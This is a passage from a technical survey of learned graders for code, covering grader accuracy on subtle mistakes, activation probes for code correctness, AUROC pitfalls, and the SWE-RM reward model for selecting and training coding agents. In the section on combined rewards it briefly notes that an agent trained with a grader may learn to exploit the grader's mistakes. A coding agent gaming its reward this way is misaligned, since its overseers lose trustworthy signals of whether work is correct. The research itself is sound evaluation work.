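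The weak models' wrong solutions often contained obvious flaws such as self-contradictions. The strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution was tidy but wrong. When the generator was strong, a more capable grader didn't help much. Neither GPT-4o nor the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved results by more than about 10 points.

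Venkatkrishna and colleagues present their small loss as a contrast to this finding, but the two results are compatible. Their study changed which model wrote the code while keeping the size of the mistakes roughly constant, and found a modest effect. The other study let stronger models make their own kinds of mistakes, and found a large effect. Together, the results suggest that graders do worse mostly because the mistakes are subtler, not because the code's style is different.

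The effect might be smaller for code. Zhou and colleagues tested no programs, and their graders had no special training. A mathematical solution also comes with an argument that can persuade a grader, while the grader has to work through a bare program. Aletheia doesn't test this because it has no set in which strong generators write near-correct programs. If the best grader's losses from these two changes simply added up, it would choose correctly in about 62% of such lists, but this is only a rough guess because the changes could easily make each other worse.

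The near-correct set also leaves out wrong programs that pass more than 90% of their tests, which may be the hardest to catch.

### Choosing the best program and judging a single one

Aletheia's graders are asked to pick the correct program from a list, and being able to compare programs makes this easier than a reviewer's usual task of judging a single program that may be wrong. Suppose a grader is too strict and gives a correct program only a 40% chance of being right. It still picks that program if it gives the wrong ones 20%, but it would reject the same program if it had to judge it alone.

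The edits that Moon and colleagues studied mostly made judges stricter or more lenient overall. When a judge must pick one program from a list, a shift that affects every program equally doesn't change the choice, but it can matter a great deal when the judge assesses a single program. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which tests whether models recognize correct implementations of precisely described tasks, warns that more elaborate prompts can worsen a model's excessive criticism of correct code. High accuracy on Aletheia therefore doesn't show how often a grader that has to approve programs one at a time would wrongly accept or reject them.

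### Newer generators

By late 2026, people were using learned graders on code by much newer models than Aletheia's. *More with Less* (2026) compares two systems that translate scientific software, using three generators, including Kimi K2.7 Code. After earlier automated checks, the researchers used another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to check 999 of the translations again. This second check lowered one system's pass rates by 8.3% to 17.3% and the other's by 6.5% to 19.1%, depending on the generator, and accepted no translation that the earlier checks had rejected.

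The grader's confidence was also high, with a median of 95%, and fell below 80% for only 57 translations (5.7%). The researchers take this to mean that a person could feasibly spot-check the uncertain cases. But confidence and strictness don't measure how often the grader was right, and checking only those 57 translations would miss any mistakes it made with high confidence. Those mistakes may matter most if better generators make more coherent errors, as Zhou and colleagues found outside of code, so the person would also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

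## Reading correctness from a model's internal activations

The most accurate graders in Aletheia could write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning before choosing a program, which may be impractical for developers with many programs to check. In November 2026, Campos and colleagues tested how much they could learn about a program's correctness from a single *forward pass*, in which a model reads the task and the program once and answers Yes or No. One of the two models in the study, gpt-oss-20b, would have generated about 1,100 tokens per program if it had reasoned first.

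Developers can use a signal from one pass to choose which programs to send to a test suite, a slower grader or a person, so the signal can be useful without being very accurate. But they fit most such signals on programs they have already tested, so the study measures which ones still work after a distribution shift.

### Is the program correct, and is the verdict correct?

Campos and colleagues predict both *program correctness*, which is whether the program passes all its tests, and *verdict correctness*, which is whether the model's Yes or No agrees with the tests. For example, a model that rejects a program that fails its tests has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program.

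Predictions of whether a program is correct help a developer decide which programs to test, while predictions of whether the model's verdict is correct help them decide whether to accept that verdict or run a fuller check.

A probe trained to detect correctness can easily end up detecting something else, such as the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sorted models' answers to mathematics and film questions by whether they were correct and whether the model then judged them correct. The two usually agree, so a probe that separates correct answers from wrong ones could be detecting either, and Lu therefore looked at cases where they conflict. In all eight tests on a new subject, a direction fitted only to correctness labels ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected.

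A probe like this mostly detects whether the model judges its answer to be correct, so it is little help in finding mistakes in answers that the model judges correct. Lu's experiments covered only confident judgments and didn't include code, but they are a good reason to test separately how well a probe predicts the model's judgment and how well it predicts actual correctness.

### Six predictors

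Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token. Most of the predictors use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers Yes or No.

| Predictor | What it measures | Needs labeled programs | Computation beyond the Yes/No pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the answer | No | None |
| EigenScore | Agreement among several programs for one problem | No | Several sampled programs |
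| Linear probe | Weighted sum of the whole hidden state | Yes | None |
| LAT | Position along a "correctness direction" | Yes | One pass with another prompt |
| Counterfactual simulation | Effect of swapping part of the hidden state into other runs | Yes | 16 passes |
| Value probe | Six numbers from the same part of the hidden state | Yes | None |

To predict program correctness, confidence is the probability of Yes. For verdict correctness, it is the probability of whichever answer the model gave.

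EigenScore assumes that a model that can solve a problem will write similar programs each time. It measures how much the model's hidden states vary across these programs and gives one score for the whole problem.

LAT takes pairs of correct and wrong programs for the same problem and subtracts the model's hidden state for one program from its hidden state for the other. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most and scores a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The researchers used LAT only for program correctness.

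### Swapping part of a hidden state

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) introduced counterfactual simulation and the value probe in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. An ordinary probe can use any feature that correlates with correctness in its training data, including features that don't correlate with it on other data. Huang and colleagues instead looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the model's answer, which they expected to predict correctness more reliably on unfamiliar inputs.

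Campos and colleagues compare the search to using a debugger. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run then produces the second run's output, that variable controls the output.

A language model has no named variables to copy, and its assessment of a program is probably spread across many of the numbers in the hidden state. The researchers therefore train a *subspace*, a small set of directions in the hidden state, and swap only the part that lies along them:

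*h*(new) = *h*(base) + *RR*ᵀ (*h*(source) − *h*(base))

*h*(base) is the hidden state in the run being modified, and *h*(source) is the state being copied from. The columns of the matrix *R* are the subspace's directions, six in this study. Multiplying by *RR*ᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the rest.

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the subspace is the first of them. The base is (−2, 5, 1) and the source is (3, 0, 4). The source minus the base is (5, −5, 3), and *RR*ᵀ reduces this to (5, 0, 0). Adding that to the base gives the new state, (3, 5, 1), which has the first number from the source and the other two from the base.

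Training uses only programs for which the model's verdict was right, and it leaves the model unchanged. If the source's verdict is Yes and the base's is No, the procedure adjusts *R* until the swap changes the base run's answer to Yes. If the verdicts already agree, the swap should leave the answer the same. The share of swaps that produce the intended verdict on new pairs measures how well the subspace controls the answer.

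Counterfactual simulation then copies a new program's subspace values into 16 fixed base runs. If those runs consistently produce the new program's verdict, that verdict counts as probably right. The value probe instead fits an ordinary classifier to the six subspace values, without copying them into other runs. To predict whether the verdict is correct, it scores a program by |*p*(Yes) − ½|, so probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 both score 0.45, while 0.55 scores 0.05.

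The approach had worked well on language tasks. In one, a model judged whether an item's price fell within a given range. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the AUROC for predicting the model's mistakes fell from 0.96 to 0.63 with an ordinary probe, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 with counterfactual simulation. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests.

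### Two models judging their own programs

Campos and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each write ten programs per problem and then judge its own programs. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and the language comparison used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers repeated every experiment on three splits of the problems.

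Both models judged correctness poorly, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepted too many of its programs: 71.7%, when only 40.2% passed their tests. These figures and its balanced accuracy of 58.3% imply that it accepted about 82% of the correct programs and 65% of the wrong ones. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss accepted too few of its programs: 44.6%, when 80.4% passed. It accepted about half of the correct ones and a quarter of the wrong ones.

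The one-word format put gpt-oss at a disadvantage because it normally reasons before answering. On a sample of 498 programs, a moderate amount of reasoning raised its balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%.

### A new programming language

The next table shows how well four of the predictors identified correct verdicts. "New" means the researchers fitted the predictor on one language and tested it on another.

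| Verdict correctness (AUROC) | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe lost most of its advantage over confidence when the language changed, while the value probe, which uses the subspace, lost little. Across the six language pairs, the value probe beat the best method that didn't use the subspace by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063).

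Probes on randomly chosen six-dimensional subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the trained subspace, so the result isn't just due to six numbers leaving less room for overfitting. Counterfactual simulation did no better than the value probe, so swapping is useful for finding the subspace but not for scoring each program. Training still takes several GPU-hours per layer.

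The method gave no significant advantage for gpt-oss. In some of that model's layers, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but the value probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58, about the same as with random subspaces. A subspace can therefore control whether the model answers Yes or No without indicating whether that answer is justified. Huang and colleagues had found a similar limit in their language tasks, where better control generally came with better prediction, but no longer did once the swaps succeeded nearly every time.

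The subspace also didn't help with program correctness. In new languages, Qwen3-Coder's value probe scored 0.81, LAT 0.80 and confidence 0.76. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe fell from 0.86 to 0.69. Confidence hardly changed and also scored 0.69. Since confidence requires no labeled programs, it is a sensible first choice for deciding which programs to test in a new language.

Switching programming languages while keeping the same kind of problem is a larger change than renaming variables, but still a fairly mild test. Moving to another benchmark also changes what the programs have to do.

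### A new benchmark

| Qwen3-Coder (AUROC) | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict correctness** | | | | |
| Confidence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Value probe | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| **Program correctness** | | | | |
| Confidence | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
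| Linear probe | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Value probe | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Each arrow points from the benchmark used for fitting to the one used for testing. When Campos and colleagues fitted the predictors on contest problems and tested them on library tasks, every trained predictor of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts did slightly worse than guessing. The value probe transferred in the other direction, but was only a little better than confidence. For gpt-oss, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

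Qwen3-Coder's acceptance rates suggest one reason. On LiveCodeBench, about three-quarters of both its Yes and No verdicts were right. On BigCodeBench, its No verdicts were about as reliable, but fewer than half of its Yes verdicts were right. The value probe's score treats a clear Yes and a clear No as equally trustworthy, so it would rank many false accepts near the top.

Program correctness transferred much better. A probe fitted on contest problems scored 0.66 on library tasks, close to the 0.69 of a probe fitted on library tasks. But these figures don't show that the probe can tell a correct program from a wrong one.

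### How to reach 0.90 without looking at the program

The lazy grader described earlier gives all ten programs for an easy problem a score of 0.8, and nine of them are correct. It gives all ten programs for a hard problem 0.2, and one of them is correct.

To calculate its AUROC, we compare each of the ten correct programs with each of the ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the correct program is for the easy problem and the wrong one is for the hard problem. The correct program has the higher score.
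- In one pair, it is the other way around, and the wrong program has the higher score.
- In 18 pairs, both programs are for the same problem, so their scores are tied. Ties count as half.

The overall AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. *Within-problem AUROC* uses only the 18 pairs from the same problem. All of these are ties, so it is 0.50, the same as guessing.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula:

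overall AUROC = *λ* × within-problem AUROC + (1 − *λ*) × between-problem AUROC

where *λ* is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. It is 18% here, but it shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. With 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs, or 0.36%, come from the same problem. A score that also ranked every program perfectly within its own problem would raise the overall AUROC only from 0.900 to 0.902.

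Real evaluations are similar. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which studies models' answers to reasoning questions, about 99% of pairs consisted of answers to different questions. One measure of certainty had an AUROC of 0.80 overall but only 0.58 among answers to the same question.

Campos and colleagues found the same pattern in code. In new languages, every predictor of program correctness had a within-problem AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 overall. Given one correct and one wrong program for the same problem, such a predictor would score the correct one higher only about 60% of the time. For verdict correctness, the trained predictors had within-problem AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.65. The value probe's advantage for Qwen3-Coder came mainly from identifying problems on which the model was an unreliable judge.

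The researchers also fitted a probe to Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the end of the task description, before the model had written any code. Trained and tested on the same language, this probe had an overall AUROC of 0.89 for program correctness, matching a probe on the hidden state after the model had read the finished program. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, got a similar result with a smaller Qwen model. A probe on the prompt alone scored 0.88 on 444 LiveCodeBench problems, and 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the effect of prompt length. Each problem had only one program, so these AUROCs measure only how well the probe ranks programs from different problems.

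There was some evidence of a signal beyond problem difficulty. When the language stayed the same, trained predictors for gpt-oss reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 for program correctness, but they lost this advantage when the language changed. To separate difficulty from correctness in another way, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by difficulty and found that a probe beat the judge's own confidence in all 15 groups, by 0.02 to 0.19. A probe's advantage over confidence may therefore reflect more than difficulty, although problems with the same difficulty rating can still differ a good deal.

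### Choosing problems to check

Campos and colleagues also tested whether the predictors could identify which problems a model would fail on. They averaged each predictor's scores over the model's programs for a problem, and counted the problem as solved if at least half of those programs passed. In new languages, the averaged scores from Qwen3-Coder's predictors had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84. EigenScore, which measures agreement among the programs, had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. A developer could use the averaged scores to decide which problems' programs to test first.

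These signals are of little use to a developer choosing which of ten programs for the same problem to submit. That choice requires a grader that can rank the candidates, such as SWE-RM. A low score for the problem may still be a good reason to test all ten before submitting one.

Even for choosing problems, the results may not carry over to a grader that reviews another model's code, because both models in the study judged only their own programs. Each model's activations may partly reflect how likely that model is to solve the problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which covers mathematics and code, found that the difficulty encoded in a model's activations is specific to that model and differs from people's judgments. The researchers use this to send each question to the model most likely to answer it. But knowing from a weak grader's activations that it would struggle with a problem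 does little to predict whether a stronger generator solved it.

Studies of coding agents have found similar problems with overall AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested predictors based on an agent's work so far. Their AUROC was 0.73 to 0.75 overall but only 0.50 to 0.54 among attempts at the same task.

When several generators attempt the same task, the within-task figure can also be misleading. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), predictors based on the agent's work scored 0.60 to 0.61 within an issue, while knowing only which model made the attempt gave 0.72. A grader tested on programs from both strong and weak generators could likewise score well by recognizing the stronger generator's programs, which wouldn't help it find the mistakes in them.

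### Other probes for code

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, adapted LAT to code and used it to pick the correct program out of four for the same task. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method succeeded in 41% to 61% of tasks when they fitted the direction on other tasks from the same benchmark. This usually fell to between 26% and 48% when they fitted it on a different benchmark.

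The test may have been easier than it looks, because the correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written all three wrong ones. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability succeeded in only 5% to 6% of BigCodeBench tasks, far below chance, which suggests that the reference solutions looked unlike model-written code. A direction that partly detects authorship could therefore score well. In a second experiment, however, all the candidates came from the same model, and ranking them with LAT still raised the success rate on HumanEval by a relative 21%.

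*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and method. No combination was best throughout. Averaging the hidden states over the whole program generally worked better on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token worked better on HumanEval.

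With the best settings for BigCodeBench, accuracy also depended heavily on the data used to fit the direction. For Mistral, the method picked the correct program in 73.5% of tasks when the researchers fitted the direction on other BigCodeBench tasks, 36.3% when they used another benchmark, and 24.6% when they used tasks generated by a language model.

To remove differences in style, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues inserted small bugs into the reference solutions and fitted new directions on the resulting pairs. On BigCodeBench, these directions separated original programs from altered ones very accurately but didn't help pick the correct program in the original test. This would make sense if the earlier directions had relied partly on style. But inserted bugs may also differ too much from the mistakes that models make, a problem CriticGPT's developers found when they trained on inserted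 bugs.

Developers may not need a separate judging pass. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) proposes reading the activations while the model writes, so that developers could intervene before it finishes a bad program. Campos and colleagues compared a probe on the hidden state at the end of the generated code with a probe on the judging pass. The first probe did at least as well as the second when the language stayed the same. In new languages, it did slightly better for Qwen3-Coder (0.80 against 0.78) and slightly worse for gpt-oss (0.67 against 0.70).

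All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies generally don't provide if they offer the model only through an online service. As a workaround, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) explores running a second model, with only 0.5 billion parameters, on the developer's machine. This model processes the generated code, and a probe on its activations estimates which parts are likely to be wrong. The probe can't use any information in the original model's activations that isn't also in the code.

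## SWE-RM: a learned grader used to select and to train coding agents

Developers can use a learned grader to select the best of n patches from a coding agent, or use its scores as the reward to train the agent. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that a grader can select patches well and still ruin an agent's training.

### Scoring a whole working record

The agent receives a GitHub issue and the repository. It spends up to 100 steps reading files, editing them and running commands, and then submits a patch. The grader reads the record of all these steps along with the patch, but runs nothing itself. It states whether the agent resolved the issue with a single token, YES or NO, and the researchers turn the probabilities of the two tokens into a score between 0 and 1:

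score = *p*(YES) / (*p*(YES) + *p*(NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Three models (Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, and Claude Sonnet 4) produced over 400,000 attempts for training, of which about 100,000 were usable. An attempt counts as correct if its patch passes the tests that the original code failed. Shum and colleagues discarded tasks that no attempt had solved, since overly strict tests or vague descriptions typically cause such failures. This removes some correct patches that were labeled wrong, but leaves in the wrong patches that pass the tests.

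The finished grader, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen team helped develop it and also makes the Qwen models in the study.

### Two graders that selected equally well

Before building SWE-RM, the researchers compared two graders, A and B, trained on less data. Both raised an agent's success rate by almost the same amount when used to choose among its attempts. When the researchers then used each grader's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

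| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct to wrong examples | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Generators of the examples | Several | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Sources of the tasks | Several | One |
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.095 higher than B's | |
| Calibration error | About a third of B's | |
| Agent trained with its scores | Steady improvement | Collapse |

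On eight randomly chosen issues, A mostly gave high scores to correct attempts and low scores to wrong ones, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped. Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to B's lower AUROC and worse calibration. That is plausible, but the graders also differ in three training choices, and the comparison uses only one training curve for each. The comparison shows that similar selection results don't guarantee similar training results, but not which property of B caused the collapse.

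### Why training needs more than a good winner

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at an issue, and two hypothetical graders score them:

| Attempt | Correct? | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both graders score attempt 1 highest, so both select a correct patch. But the study trains with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, which makes an attempt more likely if its score is above the average for that issue and less likely if it is below. The first grader's average is 0.5, so training encourages both correct attempts and discourages both wrong ones. The second grader's average is 0.65, so training discourages one of the correct attempts and encourages both wrong ones.

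AUROC partly captures this kind of mistake, but Shum and colleagues calculate it over 16,000 attempts at 500 issues, so at most 0.2% of the pairs involve two attempts at the same issue. GSPO compares only attempts at the same issue. The overall AUROC can therefore be misleading. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, an older grader from the SWE-Gym project had an AUROC of 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783, yet the attempts it selected succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM. An AUROC calculated only over pairs of attempts at the same issue would probably better predict how a grader will behave in training.

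The argument for calibration concerns the size of the reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt τ changes the model in proportion to

*r*(τ) ∇ log π(τ)

where *r*(τ) is the attempt's score and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. If attempts that score 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, training reinforces them too strongly. Shum and colleagues derive from this that a perfectly calibrated grader produces the same average update as the true labels. That isn't true in general. If 60% of attempts are correct and a grader gives every attempt 0.6, the grader is perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing from it.

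Some miscalibration is also harmless. GSPO divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the group's scores, so halving all of the first grader's scores has no effect on training, even though both correct attempts then score below 0.5. When a grader supplies the whole reward, a high calibration error is a reason to suspect the grader, but a low error doesn't guarantee that training will work and may not be necessary for it.

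### What made the grader more reliable

Graders trained on more than 20,000 examples generally made better selections as the number of attempts grew, but those trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse. More attempts give a grader more chances to overrate a wrong one. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and a grader scores 1% of the wrong attempts above every correct one. It would then pick a wrong attempt about 2% of the time with four attempts and 15% of the time with 32.

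*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a grader trained on only 4,238 benchmark attempts. The grader's pick succeeded 49.2% of the time when it chose between two attempts and 45.6% when it chose among eight. A random pick would have succeeded about 58% of the time.

SWE-RM's selection improved little beyond 25,000 training examples, but the calibration of its scores continued to improve. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about 0.07 with 100,000.

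The ratio of correct to wrong examples mostly affected calibration too.

| Correct to wrong examples | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Success after selection, Flash | Success after selection, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
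| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

Much of this calibration error probably comes from a mismatch in base rates. At a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training examples are correct, so the grader learns to give low scores. Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds about 67% of the time, and the gap of 56 percentage points is close to the grader's calibration error. If this explanation is right, developers could remove much of the error by adjusting the scores, without retraining the grader. They would have to repeat the adjustment as the agent's success rate rose.

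Shum and colleagues also compared graders trained on attempts by the agent they would later grade, by Claude Sonnet 4, or by both. The mixture gave the highest AUROC for both Flash and Max, by about 0.02. For Flash, it also cut the calibration error to 0.033, from 0.148 with Flash's own attempts and 0.113 with Claude's. It didn't consistently improve selection, which for Max reached 70.2% with the mixture and 71.0% with Max's own attempts, a difference of four issues out of 500. Inala and colleagues had similarly found that training on several generators gave the best overall results.

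A grader without such protection can do well on one generator and fail on another. Wang and colleagues trained a grader only to predict whether an agent's work succeeded. When it chose among four attempts, it did 7.0 points better than random choice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 8.1 points worse for Claude Opus 4.5. They then trained a version that also predicted 24 other features, such as whether the agent had tested too little or misunderstood the user. This version beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

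When Wang and colleagues pooled both models' attempts, the same grader gained 14.8 points with four attempts, much more than on either model alone. It may therefore have learned partly to prefer one model's work. The comparison isn't exact because each test includes only issues with both successful and failed attempts.

The last factor is whether the grader can read the whole record of an attempt. An attempt that exceeds its token limit gets no score, so the grader can't choose it even if it is correct. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which most earlier graders had, only 12.5% of attempts fit, and selection reached 67.4%. With 128,000 tokens, 99.5% fit and selection reached 73.0%, and with 256,000, all fit and selection reached 74.4%.

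### Choosing among 32 attempts

The final grader chose one of 32 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Share of issues resolved | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym's grader | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE's grader | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| Agentless (generated tests) | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
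| DeepSWE (generated tests) | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

For Qwen3-Coder-Max, three of the four older methods did worse than a single attempt. This may be partly because the two older graders accept much shorter records, 32,000 tokens for SWE-Gym's and 76,000 for DeepSWE's.

SWE-RM was trained on attempts by both Qwen agents, so its two largest results don't test it on an unfamiliar agent. The training data included no attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, and SWE-RM still beat the next-best method by 4.2 points on that agent's attempts. But OpenHands-LM-32B is weaker than the Qwen agents, so the study doesn't test SWE-RM on a stronger agent it hadn't seen.

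Making 32 full attempts at every issue takes a lot of compute, and some later graders intervene while the agent is still working. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a grader that supplies rewards during training and later discards weak actions before the agent pursues them. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small models to guide larger agents during a run. Each of the six agents tested resolved a larger share of issues with a trained 4-billion-parameter critic than with the same critic before training, with gains of 1.2% to 14.4%. A grader may therefore help an agent much larger than itself, though giving useful advice is a different skill from recognizing a wrong patch.

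### Adding a learned score to the tests

For training, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the result of the tests:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 1 + score | 1 to 2 |
| The patch fails the tests | score | 0 to 1 |
| The agent doesn't finish | −0.5 + score | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A passing patch never receives a lower reward than a failing one, however low its grader score. The score only affects how attempts with the same outcome rank against each other. If two patches pass and the grader gives them 0.9 and 0.2, their rewards are 1.9 and 1.2.

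The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with several types of reward and then gave it one attempt at each issue. On SWE-bench Verified, tests plus SWE-RM reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. SWE-RM alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final result. The researchers think its detailed scores helped early on and its mistakes did more damage later, although an agent may also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. The results on other benchmarks were similar:

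| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated grader | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 issues and could partly be luck, but the combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks. The last row is limited evidence about calibration because it uses a different grader, neither A nor B. That grader had only 5,000 training examples, all generated by Claude Sonnet 4, so it was probably worse than SWE-RM in several ways.

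The main benefit of a combined reward is that the agent can learn from issues on which every attempt fails. When tests are the only reward, these issues give GRPO and GSPO no signal, which also protects the agent from test suites that reject every reasonable patch. A combined reward removes that protection, because the grader alone determines what the agent learns from the failed attempts.

Small differences in score can then have a large effect, because GSPO divides by the spread. A group of failed attempts that score 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08 produces the same training signal as a group that scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. This helps if the grader recognizes good patches that the tests wrongly reject, and hurts if the differences are noise. Shum and colleagues left out training problems that were too hard or too easy, which should make such groups less common.

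*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of such a bonus matters. After the agent makes several attempts at an issue, the same model compares the failed ones in pairs and decides which made more useful progress. It sees the reference patch only while judging. The comparisons determine a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so failed attempts always get a lower reward than successful ones.

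With a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0% to 33.2%. Random bonuses in the same range gave 30.9%, so the improvement came from the model's comparisons, not just from giving failed attempts different rewards. Giving bonuses to successful attempts as well didn't help further.

A strong enough grader might replace the tests altogether. The grader in *Dockerless* writes two to four questions about an issue, such as where the fix should take effect, and sends agents to search the repository for answers. The agents can read files but can't run the program. The grader's AUROC on attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues was 0.810, compared with 0.667 for DeepSWE's grader. The evaluation didn't include SWE-RM.

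| Reward during training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE's grader | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Dockerless came close to the tests, but the tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so even a grader that added nothing would have trailed them by at most 3.6. Dockerless also receives the reference patch, which SWE-RM doesn't. Its AUROC was 0.783 even without any questions, so searching the repository accounts for only a small part of its accuracy. Training tasks taken from GitHub come with a reference patch, but new issues don't, so Dockerless can't select patches for them.

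### Judging one attempt at a time

Selection and GSPO both compare several attempts at the same issue, but a reviewer often has only one attempt and must decide whether to accept it. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a 30-billion-parameter grader for this task, first on explanations written by GPT-5.5 and then with reinforcement learning, using test results as labels. The grader reads an agent's record and explains its verdict before giving it.

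The grader's accuracy on 43,445 attempts at issues it hadn't seen rose from 57% before training to 66% after learning from the explanations and 78% after reinforcement learning. Accepting every attempt would also have scored 66%, because 66% of them succeeded. The untrained model came close to doing this, rejecting only 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts.

The trained grader accepted 85% of successful attempts and 36% of failed ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Its balanced accuracy was only about 60% on R2E-Gym, one of the three task collections. All the attempts came from the same generator, so these figures don't include any accuracy lost when the generator changes.

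### Success that tests don't measure

Tests were used both to label SWE-RM's training data and to score the agents it selected or trained, so those final scores don't show whether the grader learned the tests' mistakes. Shum and colleagues argue that a large and varied training set lets a grader learn to judge correctness in general despite noisy labels, but such a training set is less likely to help with the kinds of bugs that many test suites miss.

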